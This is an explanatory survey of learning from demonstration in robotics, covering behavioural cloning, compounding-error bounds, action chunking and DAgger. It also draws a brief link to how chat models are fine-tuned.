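# Learning from demonstration in robotics and what AI alignment took from it

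## What is learning from demonstration, and why did roboticists want it?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of a teacher performing it. It developed in robotics, where the usual alternative was to program every movement by hand. It has also been called programming by demonstration, imitation learning and teaching by showing. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, list about a dozen such names and warn that authors use them inconsistently. The language models behind chatbots are now trained partly this way, in one stage of the process, so people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, have reason to care how the method works and how it fails.

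Chernova and Thomaz imagine a household robot that has to load the dishwasher in a home it has never been in. The cupboards are in unfamiliar places, and the household has its own rules, such as keeping the red-handled knife out of the dishwasher because it rusts. The robot's programmers could not have known these details. So the owner steers the robot's arm through the job once or twice while a computer records the camera image and the arm's movement many times a second. This recording is a *demonstration*, a series of pairs that each consist of a situation and the action the teacher took in it. The robot must learn a *policy* from it, a rule that picks an action in every situation, including ones that differ from the lesson, such as when the plates are stacked differently. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) defines the field as the development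 of policies from examples that map states to actions.

The plainest way to get from the recording to the policy is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the demonstration as a set of questions with known answers. Write the recorded pairs as (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on up to (s_N, a_N), where s is a situation and a the teacher's action, and write π(s) for the action that the policy picks in situation s. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy that makes the average

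(1/N) × [ℓ(π(s₁), a₁) + … + ℓ(π(s_N), a_N)]

as small as possible, where ℓ is a penalty for differing from the teacher. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to tell cats from dogs. The sum covers only situations that the teacher met, and no term in it depends on what happens after the learner acts. Much of the later trouble with the method comes from those two facts.

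A *reward function* takes another route. It is a rule that scores situations or actions, say one point for each clean plate and minus fifty for a broken one, and the learner tries to collect as high a total as it can. Writing r for the score at each step, the learner maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number a little below one that makes distant rewards count for less. Searching for a good policy by trial and error against such a score is reinforcement learning. A reward function tells the learner what counts as success without telling it how to get there, and somebody has to write one that leaves nothing out. A score that counts clean items will send the red-handled knife into the machine with everything else. (Inverse reinforcement learning, a later idea, tries to infer the score from the demonstration.)

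### Why show a machine instead of programming it

Manufacturers became interested in learning from demonstration at the start of the 1980s because programming robots by hand was tedious and maintaining the programs was expensive, according to *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008). Once researchers began to picture robots in homes, they also wanted a way for owners who could not program to teach the robots. Chernova and Thomaz argue that nobody can program in advance everything a robot needs to know in a changing, untidy place.

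Some skills are also hard to program because the people who have them cannot say what they do. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) calls these skills sub-cognitive and gives the example of operating the gantry cranes that move containers between dock and ship on a swinging rope. Control theory offered no optimal strategy for these cranes. Some operators did far better than others, and better than the automatic systems, but could not explain how. Sammut's answer was to ask for demonstrations instead of explanations. His group at the University of New South Wales also had a commercial use in mind. The university's *Behavioural Cloning* page notes the high cost of training a 747 pilot and suggests that a system able to identify unsuitable candidates early would save airlines a lot of money.

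Roboticists also wanted demonstrations because they can speed up learning. A robot that learns by trial and error alone has an enormous number of things to try, and a good example gives it a place to start. Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, found that the benefit depends on what the learner takes from the example. One of his tasks was a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it straight up, so the learner had to swing it back and forth to build momentum and then catch it at the top. A teacher supplied five successful runs. When Schaal used them to set the learner's initial policy, it swung the pendulum correctly from the first trial but took as long to learn to balance it at the top as a learner that had started from scratch. He then used the same five runs to fit a model of how the pendulum moves, and had the learner practise on that model five times after each real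 trial. This learner needed only two or three real trials to swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

Schaal repeated the exercise with a real robot arm that had to keep a pole upright, as a person balances a broom on the palm. Without help, the robot needed ten to twenty trials before it could reliably keep the pole up for more than a minute. After a person balanced a pole in front of its two cameras for thirty seconds, it needed only one trial. The robot had again used the demonstration to learn how poles fall and worked out its own responses from that, although people often cite the result as a success for imitation. Schaal had good reason not to copy the person's responses directly. The images reached the robot about an eighth of a second late, and people balance poles partly by keeping track of things in their heads that no camera records, so a policy fitted to their visible movements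 could easily drop the pole. The experiment is strong evidence that demonstrations save time, but if anything it suggests caution about plain copying.

### From pole balancers to imitation learning

Pole balancing was already an old test by then. Stanford's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", a 1964 paper by Widrow and F. W. Smith. Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers that Learn* (2026) describes Widrow's learning machine, the Adaline, as a shoebox-sized box with knobs and switches, equivalent to a single artificial neuron. According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, the Adaline learned to balance a pole on a cart while an existing controller kept the pole up. It received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of tilt, and its trainers adjusted it until it put out the appropriate force.

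That is behavioural cloning in all but name. In a 1996 survey, Sammut credits the first demonstration to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who cloned human pole balancers in 1990. But Widrow and Smith's paper dates from 1964, so the practice seems to be about twenty-five years older than the label, although the controller that the Adaline copied was not necessarily a person.

Factory engineers took a different approach, known as teach-in, guiding or playback. An operator drove the robot through a job by remote control while the system recorded the gripper's position, the forces on the object, and the locations of the obstacles and the target. Pure playback repeats the motion exactly, so it works as long as every part arrives in the same spot. Billard and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s tried to overcome this limit with symbolic reasoning, the dominant approach in artificial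 intelligence at the time. Their programs divided the recording into subgoals called keypoints, such as "gripper above the part, turned this way", and connected them with simple point-to-point movements that robots could already make. The programs then translated the sequence into "if-then" rules about relations like "close-to", "in contact" and "grasp-object". Each demonstration became a graph of states linked by actions, and the system could merge the graphs from several demonstrations of one task into a single plan.

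The weak point of these systems was the dictionary, because engineers had to define terms such as "close-to" numerically in advance and supply all the basic movements. The robot could therefore learn to put familiar steps in a new order, but it couldn't learn new steps. These systems could, however, learn hierarchies, rules and loops, which methods that copy the raw path of the arm handle badly. Münch and colleagues, who brought machine learning into this line of work to recognise the basic movements, acknowledged that a sequence of discrete actions was only part of the problem, since the motors still needed continuous paths to follow. They and others of the period also asked the teacher to watch the robot try the task and then supply more examples in the regions that the first ones had missed.

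By the late 1980s the symbolic wave had, in the words of Billard and colleagues, "lost its thrust". Machine learning and biology revived the subject. Machine learning contributed neural networks and hidden Markov models (statistical models of sequences), which could extract a general movement from several noisy recordings, so the robot no longer had to reproduce one of them. Engineers, by then building humanoid robots, read about the neural mechanisms of imitation in primates and the stages in which children learn to imitate. They borrowed the vocabulary, and "programming by demonstration" gave way to "imitation learning". Teaching also became easier, since a person could now move the robot's arm by hand, wear a data glove, or perform in front of a camera. The change may not have been deep. Billard and colleagues, who were part of the revival, judged in 2008 that much current work followed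 a concept very similar to the old one and that progress had mostly affected the interfaces.

The revival did divide the problem into four questions: what to imitate, how, when, and whom. Billard and colleagues illustrate the first with a robot that learns to move a chess queen forward from several demonstrations that start with the hand in different places. The parts of the motion that vary between demonstrations presumably do not matter, so the robot can treat the parts that stay the same as the task. It can then build a measure of how faithful an attempt is, with a weight on each component of the skill, and look for the movement that scores best. The second question is how the robot can carry out the skill with its own body, whose limbs may be longer or shorter than the teacher's, which leads to what roboticists call the correspondence problem. By the same account, the questions of when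 and whom to imitate had gone largely unexplored, understandably, since in a laboratory the right teacher is the person holding the robot's arm and the lesson starts when the experimenter presses record.

### Learning to Fly

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from the logs of people flying a simulated aircraft. The experiment is simple enough to understand in full, and it ran into several of the field's later problems. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the procedure in detail.

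The group altered a flight simulator so that every time the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or the flaps, the program wrote a line to a log. Each line held twenty values. Some described the aircraft, such as its altitude, airspeed, compass heading and the angle of its wings, and the rest gave the settings of the controls. Three people flew the same plan thirty times each. It had seven stages:

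1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly to a point 32,000 feet from the start.
3. Turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees.
4. At a north–south distance of 42,000 feet, turn left, back towards the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend, keeping in line.
7. Land.

A flight could produce up to 1,000 control actions, so the ninety flights gave about 90,000 events.

The researchers had to make several judgements to turn this log into a policy. A pilot reacts to something seen a second or more earlier, or anticipates something that has not happened yet, so it would be wrong to pair each stick movement with the state of the aircraft at that instant. Nobody could tell what the pilot had been responding to, so the researchers estimated it by pairing each action with the state of the simulation some fixed time before. They kept the three pilots' data apart because people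 fly the same plan in different ways. One holds altitude with the throttle, another with small movements of the elevators, and a mixture of the two could be worse than either. They also discarded most of the small stick readings, because many were only values the stick passed through when a pilot pushed it over to bank the aircraft and then let it return to the centre.

A program called C4.5 did the learning by building decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no tests on the data that end in a choice. For each stage of the flight, it built four trees, one each for the elevators, the rollers (which tilt the wings), the thrust and the flaps, making twenty-eight trees per pilot. The researchers then cut back each tree step by step until the simulated aircraft went out of control, and kept the smallest version that still flew. Under the resulting elevator rule for take-off, if the nose was already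 more than 4 degrees up, the autopilot held it level; if the nose was lower and the aircraft was moving, the autopilot pulled back hard. Because the autopilot acted with the same delay as the human, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to where the pilot had put it.

To fly the plane, the group converted the trees into C code inside the simulator. Hand-written code decided which stage the flight had reached and when to move on to the next, so the autopilot had learned how to turn and how to descend, but not that a descent comes after a turn. Within a stage, the trees worked together well, although nobody had designed them to. In the left turn, two trees with no link between them produced a properly coordinated turn. One banked the aircraft until the wings reached a certain tilt, and the other pulled the nose up in proportion to that tilt.

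The autopilot flew more smoothly than a faithful copy of a human pilot would have. Human pilots fidget, overcorrect and make up for lapses in attention. These stray actions follow no pattern, so they end up on branches of the tree supported by few examples, and pruning removes them. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had already seen this "clean-up effect" in pole balancing. Bratko (1997) also reports it in a summary of cloning experiments that included an F-16 simulator, cranes and a machine tool that cuts metal with electric sparks. Standard learning programs had produced successful clones in all of these domains, according to the summary. The clean-up effect removes only random mistakes, because the learning program cannot distinguish a mistake the teacher makes every time from part of the skill.

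Pruning also cannot help when a log is accurate but does not show which variable affects the other. C4.5 could use every column of the log except the one it was predicting, so a tree for thrust could in principle have chosen the setting from the airspeed. Such a rule might summarise the data well, but at take-off an autopilot that waited for airspeed before opening the throttle would never gain any. A pilot knows that thrust produces airspeed, but the log does not record this.

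The clones produced by this early work were brittle, which Bain and Sammut later attributed to the absence of any goal. The autopilot had a collection of responses but no representation of what they were for, so it could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. If a pilot never strayed from the flight plan, the log would contain no examples of how to recover from a slightly wrong turn. Errors can then compound, because one mistake puts the learner in situations the demonstrations never covered, which leads to the next mistake. Some noise during training helped to a degree, but Bain and Sammut preferred to split the problem in two, learning first what the pilot was trying to achieve and then which actions achieve it.

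### Chat models, and how to tell whether a lesson travelled

A chat model is trained in a similar way. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which makes it fluent but gives it no settled habit of answering questions. Its developers then collect good answers that people have written to a range of requests, and the model trains to predict those answers piece by piece. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it is behavioural cloning with the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward function for a round of reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes its own answers and shifts towards the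 ones that score well. The steps from comparisons to reinforcement learning are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Laboratories have since added more stages and often let other models write the examples or make the judgements, but demonstrations still come before preferences. Developers also answer the neglected question of whom to imitate when they decide whom to hire.

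The likeness alone does not show that alignment researchers learned from roboticists, because two fields that copy human behaviour will meet the same difficulties even if neither reads the other's work. So it helps to ask which of three things happened to each lesson. A lesson was *carried over* if alignment papers cite the robotics work or share authors with it. It was *rediscovered* if alignment researchers met the same failure and worked out an answer independently. It was *neglected* if a remedy was already known, alignment researchers did not use it, and somebody has reported the resulting harm. The test is rough, because a citation can be a courtesy and researchers pick up ideas in conversations and lectures that they never cite. Neglect requires reported harm because a remedy that made sense for a robot arm may have been useless for a language model, in which case alignment researchers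 were right not to use it.

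## Why does a copied skill fall apart as the task gets longer?

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, began teaching a neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network, called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was tiny, with just under 5,000 connections. A video image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels fed 960 input units, which fed five hidden units, which in turn fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered towards the centre of the most active group of output units, so it could take a direction between two of them.

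Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 artificial road pictures. Drawing them took about six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes. The network drove a 400-metre path through the campus woods at 3.5 miles per hour, but it had trouble with curves sharper than those in the artificial pictures. He then switched to behavioural cloning, in which a person drove the van and the network learned to predict the person's steering from the camera image.

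Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, saw two problems with this. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to get back there after drifting to one side. And a long straight stretch supplies so many similar images that the network forgets what it has learned about curves. His fix manufactured the missing lessons in software, in a cycle of four steps:

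1. The computer takes one camera image and shifts it sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. It moves nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. The result is fifteen views of the road, as if the van stood up to 1.75 metres off its actual line.
2. It corrects the driver's steering direction for each shifted view, to allow for the extra distance from the centre of the road.
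3. The fifteen new pairs replace fifteen of the 200 in a store of recent road scenes. Ten of the discarded scenes are the ones that the network already predicts best, which stops straight road from taking over. The other five are random picks, because a store that lost only its easy scenes would slowly fill up with the driver's momentary mistakes.
4. The network makes one training pass over the 200 scenes.

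After about fifty cycles, or roughly five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) also reports drives among obstacles, on and off the road, with a laser rangefinder as a second sensor.

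The fix worked because a van on a road goes wrong mostly by being too far to one side, and Pomerleau could calculate what the camera would then see and how the driver should respond. He supplied the knowledge of how to recover, rather than the driver. The same method doesn't work for a pilot's log, because speeds, angles and altitudes all affect one another, and no simple shift turns a good moment of a flight into a plausible bad one.

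Cloned autopilots therefore stayed fragile for longer. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) reported in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* that "Learning to Fly" and a 1994 study by Michie and Camacho had both produced complicated controllers that lacked robustness. They blamed a design that needs a memorised control setting for every range of situations, and doubted that people fly that way.

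Their own controller, for a simulated F-16 fighter, worked by repeated correction. One set of rules tested whether the aircraft had strayed far enough from its target to need action. If it had, a second set determined how much to change the control, and the controller then waited for the effect before testing again. An imperfect correction therefore led to another correction, whereas the older clones might have drifted. One author flew 90 level left turns, and the controller completed all 90 without a crash. It kept closer than the human pilot to the target bank angle and climb rate, but its altitude was off by about 35 feet on average, against the pilot's 22. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers a single manoeuvre and half of the 90 turns had supplied the training data.

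### How one mistake can cost the whole task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the fragility of clones to supervised learning's assumption that the examples a system meets in use come from the same source as its training examples, each independent of the last. This assumption roughly holds for a program that sorts photographs, because how it labels one photograph doesn't change the next, but it fails for a learner that acts, because each action helps determine the next situation.

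They also worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that a task lasts T steps (researchers call T the *horizon*) and that each step costs something between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the teacher's situations, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations that the teacher meets. Write J(π) for the learner's expected total cost and J(π\*) for the teacher's. Then

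J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because one early mistake can spoil every step after it. With the teacher in control for T steps, the learner would disagree Tε times on average, so the chance that it disagrees even once is at most Tε. When the learner is in control, it meets the same situations the teacher would have met until its first disagreement, so its chance of ever leaving the teacher's path is also at most Tε. Once it leaves, the demonstrations guarantee nothing, and it may incur the maximum loss of 1 on each of up to T steps. Multiplying the chance Tε by the loss T gives T²ε. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the total would be Tε, and doubling the length of the task would double the loss instead of quadrupling it, as the bound allows.

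Some problems reach the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), which introduced the remedy DAgger, cites one in which the clone's cost is (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε. This equals the bound if the teacher's own cost is zero. Reaching it requires a task in which one mistake ruins everything that follows, such as driving on a road with a ditch on either side. In other tasks, a competent driver can undo any mistake within a few steps, but a clone may still do badly because the demonstrations don't necessarily show how to recover.

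Ross and colleagues also quote a formula from work by Kääriäinen in 2006 on predicting sequences. During training, the learner predicts each item from the correct previous one. In use, it has to rely on its own previous output. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of mistakes over T items can be

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

The formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no values in which each value depends on the one before. One slip makes every later answer wrong, until a second slip happens to make them right again. The answer at step t is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^t], and adding this up over all T steps gives the formula. With an error rate of one in a hundred (ε = 0.01), it produces these figures:

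| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors do not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in the sequence example | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

A learner that is 99% accurate in training thus makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, where independent errors would give one. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes by more than fifty. After that the growth slows, because later slips begin to cancel earlier ones and the learner is wrong at most half the time. At 1,000 steps the bound is larger than the number of steps, so it no longer limits how many mistakes the learner could make.

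### The challenge from 2024

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound does not justify the conclusion many researchers drew from it: that cloning is inherently wasteful on long tasks and that a learner should consult its teacher as it goes.

The older argument that a clone's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length, T, has two steps. First, it estimates the clone's error rate after training on n demonstrations as roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have chosen from. Longer demonstrations need not lower that rate, because errors can cluster, with the clone matching the teacher perfectly in most runs and disagreeing at every step of a rare one. Second, it multiplies the error rate by T², as Ross and Bagnell did. This is accurate only when the errors are spread thinly, one to a run, so that each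 ruins a run that would otherwise have gone well. Each step can be accurate on its own, but under Foster and colleagues' assumptions the two worst cases cannot occur together, because clustered errors affect few runs.

Foster and colleagues therefore looked at whole runs instead of single steps. The chance that clone and teacher disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control, because both face the same situations until they first disagree. So the share of runs with a disagreement is the same on the clone's own runs as on the teacher's demonstrations, and isn't multiplied by T.

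The training method they analysed is one that engineers already use everywhere. It sets the penalty for each recorded action at log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Probabilities multiply along a run, so these logarithms add up to a penalty on the run as a whole, and the policy with the smallest total is the one that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone falls short of the teacher's total reward by at most

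8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The number of steps does not appear. If the only reward is one point for finishing the job, a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step earns up to a point, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which researchers had thought possible only with a teacher on call.

The proof assumes that the set of available policies includes the teacher's and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence on T returns. A teacher whose actions vary at random is also harder to copy. When every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and in the worst case consulting the teacher does not help. Counting disagreements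 with the teacher gives a similar guarantee to the logarithmic penalty if the learner finds a policy with none on the training data. But if imperfect training leaves some errors, their effect can be multiplied by T under counting, which the logarithmic penalty avoids.

The group tested the theory by varying the length of four tasks. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, the clone's shortfall hardly depended on length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly as the runs got longer. It rose a little in a simple game where a car avoids obstacles, and more clearly in a task where a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this clearer rise to the bracket task becoming harder with length, because the teacher networks for longer strings were more complex by their measure.

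These results show that errors need not compound, but the setting was favourable because each clone had the same network design as its teacher, which almost guaranteed that it could represent the teacher's policy. The experiments also give little evidence that the logarithmic penalty kept errors from compounding, since an ordinary squared-error penalty did about as well on the walking task.

### Robots have continuous actions

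A chess player or a language model picks from a list, so it can match its teacher exactly, but a robot sets an angle or a force that will nearly always differ slightly from the teacher's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, pointed out that both the 2010 and the 2024 results measure error by exact agreement. In their example, a learner's average distance from the correct answer shrinks as 1/n, while the chance that its answer is exactly right stays at zero.

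They then showed that such small differences can compound badly even in systems that look harmless. In their examples, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the teacher controls it, and the teacher is predictable and responds smoothly. Even so, for some of these problems, any learner restricted to smooth policies of a common kind has an error in use at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best error achievable on the teacher's data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, because the proof restricts only the kind of policy the learner produces.

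The proof uses two possible worlds, each with a teacher whose behaviour suits it. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Each teacher's behaviour would destabilise the other world, so a learner that imitates well enough to score well on the recorded data will magnify its own small errors in one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate either teacher. In a simulation of the hard case, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending the system random commands or none at all.

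This is a worst case, and there are ways to avoid it. One is to let the policy commit to several actions at a time, which is called *action chunking* and is now standard in robot learning. A policy in the middle of a chunk does not react to its own small deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and a stable system damps them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system is stable by itself. If the system is stable only under the teacher's control, no method of learning from the teacher's ordinary runs is safe in every case, so the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the teacher's commands during some demonstrations is enough, because the recordings then include small deviations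 and the teacher's responses to them. Like ALVINN's shifted images, this provides the missing data without querying the teacher again.

Converting each continuous action into a list of discrete values, as developers do when they control robots with the kind of network used for language, does not reliably stop errors from growing with the length of the task either. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, found that rounding introduces its own error, which more demonstrations do not remove. The effect of this error grows only moderately with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policies meet a strict smoothness condition. If the policies are smooth only in the ordinary sense, where a small change in situation leads to a small change in action, the effect can still grow exponentially.

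It is less clear how much this matters on actual robots. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied ninety simulated manipulation tasks with fifty human demonstrations each, then ran tests on real robots. In the simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as a policy that used chunks. Part of the reason was that people react late. The best predictor of a person's action was what the camera had recorded ten steps earlier, the same lag that Sammut's group had to estimate for its pilots. Chunking also helped by reducing the compounding of errors, and because a policy trained on chunks behaves like an average of several policies with different delays. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that compounding errors strongly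 favoured longer chunks only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered more whether the teacher's actions depended on the past. Compounding therefore partly explains why chunking, which roboticists now use almost universally, works, but it seems to be a smaller part of the explanation than the worst-case theory might suggest.

### Limited learners and unreliable teachers

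The 2024 guarantee also assumes that the learner could copy the teacher perfectly if it had enough data. Often it cannot, because its network is too small or because the teacher sees something that it does not. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues, 2025) showed that length then matters again. Even if one available policy stays close to the teacher over whole runs, training with the logarithmic penalty can select another whose gap from the teacher grows in proportion to T. The penalty becomes very large when a policy gives almost no probability to an action the teacher took, so training can reject a policy that is very good overall because of a few rare actions.

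Changing the penalty helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up a penalty step by step can lose a factor proportional to the task's length, T, in the worst case, even if it consults the teacher. A known statistical procedure can avoid this loss using the information in the demonstrations, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. They also showed that, for one simple family of sequence models, no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the growth with T if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

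Teachers who make occasional mistakes cause a different problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher whose action at each step is replaced by noise with probability η, and a learner that is meant to perform as well as the teacher would without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs can grow as (1 − η)^(−T) for a task of T steps, because runs without any noise become rare as the task gets longer. With one action in a hundred corrupted, only about one run in 150 gets through 500 steps without noise.

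If a learner can act for itself and ask the noisy teacher what to do in the situations it reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows roughly with T². This calculation assumes that the learner knows the amount and form of the noise, which the paper acknowledges is seldom realistic. Even so, it restores a strong theoretical reason to consult a teacher during training, which the 2024 result had seemed to remove.

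### What is left of the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still correct. It uses only the learner's error rate on the teacher's situations, regardless of how the learner was trained, and T²ε is the best guarantee possible from that rate alone. Foster and colleagues assumed more, namely a particular training method and a learner able to represent its teacher. They refuted the broader belief that cloning always incurs a quadratic penalty on long tasks, but they did not show that a low error rate on recordings makes a clone safe to use.

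In their own walking experiment, some policies with the squared-error penalty scored almost the same on held-out demonstrations but earned quite different rewards when they walked. Camacho and Brazdil had noticed a related problem in their autopilot, where testing each control separately on recorded flights missed how the controls affected one another in the air.

The same error rate can also lead to more or fewer failures depending on the low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands. In many robots, this controller pulls each joint towards the requested position, with adjustable stiffness and damping. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculated that the guarantee against failure is weakest for stiff, lightly damped settings and strongest for soft, heavily damped ones. An engineer who chose between such settings by their error on recorded demonstrations could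 pick the worse one, and would find out only by running the robot.

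## How did roboticists teach machines to recover from their own mistakes?

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were a guess at the situations in which a cloned policy would need lessons. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds those situations by letting the learner act. In the version that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, training goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy at all, π₁.
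2. In round i, run the task for T steps. At each step, the expert controls the machine with probability βᵢ, and the learner's current policy πᵢ controls it otherwise.
3. For every situation that came up, record the action the expert would have taken, whichever of the two was in control.
4. Add these pairs to D and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
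6. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration. In the simplest version, β is zero from then on, so the expert only labels. If the expert keeps some control for a few more rounds, a poor early policy is less likely to fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

Step 3 is the main difference from cloning. The expert supplies the correct actions for situations the learner got into, so when a car drifts towards the verge, the dataset gains a view of the verge paired with the steering that leads away from it. Pooling the data from every round also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round might fix its newest mistake but repeat an older one.

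### The cost of a single wrong action

Ross and colleagues borrowed their proof from online learning, which studies prediction problems where the questions can change after every answer. In each round the learner chooses a policy, and running it shows which situations it leads to and how often it disagrees with the expert there. *Regret* is the gap between the learner's average error over all rounds and the average error of the best single policy on the same situations. Retraining on the pooled data drives regret towards zero if the training penalty is strongly convex, which roughly means it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Simple linear models can meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not.

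At least one of the policies must do as well as the average. That policy has a low error rate on the situations that it brings about itself, whereas cloning controls the error rate only on the teacher's situations. The resulting guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + O(1).

J, π\* and T mean the same as in the bound for cloning, but ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on the pooled situations, most of which the learner reached by its own actions. The O(1) remainder does not grow with T. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT if each round includes unlimited runs, and to u²T² if each round includes a small fixed number of runs.

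The new quantity, u, measures how much one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner takes a single action and the expert controls the machine from the next step to the end, the total cost may be higher than if the expert had controlled the learner's step too. The largest such difference, over all actions and all situations the learner reaches, is u.

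The bound uTε comes from comparing runs that differ in who controls a single step. Suppose the learner controls the first ten steps of one run and the first nine of another, and the expert finishes both. The runs can differ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at step ten, and then by at most u on average. Repeating this comparison for every step gets from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner. The learner disagrees with the expert Tε times on average, so the total difference is at most uTε.

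Suppose a driving task has 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a hundred. On a wide, empty road, a good driver might be able to correct any single mistake at a cost of 5, so u is 5 and the bound allows 50 in extra cost. With a ditch on either side, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes 10,000, the same as T²ε for plain cloning. Nobody can supply a useful label for a car that is already in the ditch. DAgger may still help, because labels for the moments before the car goes in can make that less likely, but it doesn't reduce the cost of each remaining mistake.

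The value of u depends on how well the expert recovers from mistakes. The learner has to imitate those recoveries, and the guarantee does not ensure that it can. A simple policy may be able to fit ordinary driving but not ordinary driving and emergency steering together, in which case ε stays high no matter how many rounds of training it gets.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tried the method in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A kart that leaves the track falls, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

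Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because a good driver's laps are nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that switches at random between the policies trained so far, the kart still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. This is a clear success, but the game put the kart back on the track after each fall, and with a real car, mistakes in the early rounds could have been expensive.

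In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the effects of its moves. The learner saw only features of the image and chose which of four buttons to press. The stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the score was the distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. When that share fell by only a tenth each round, DAgger learned more slowly, and its score was still rising after 20 rounds.

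Ross and colleagues found that cloning stopped improving early because the recordings never showed what to do when standing right against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one. The clone often walked up to an obstacle and got stuck there. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those situations, and later policies jumped free.

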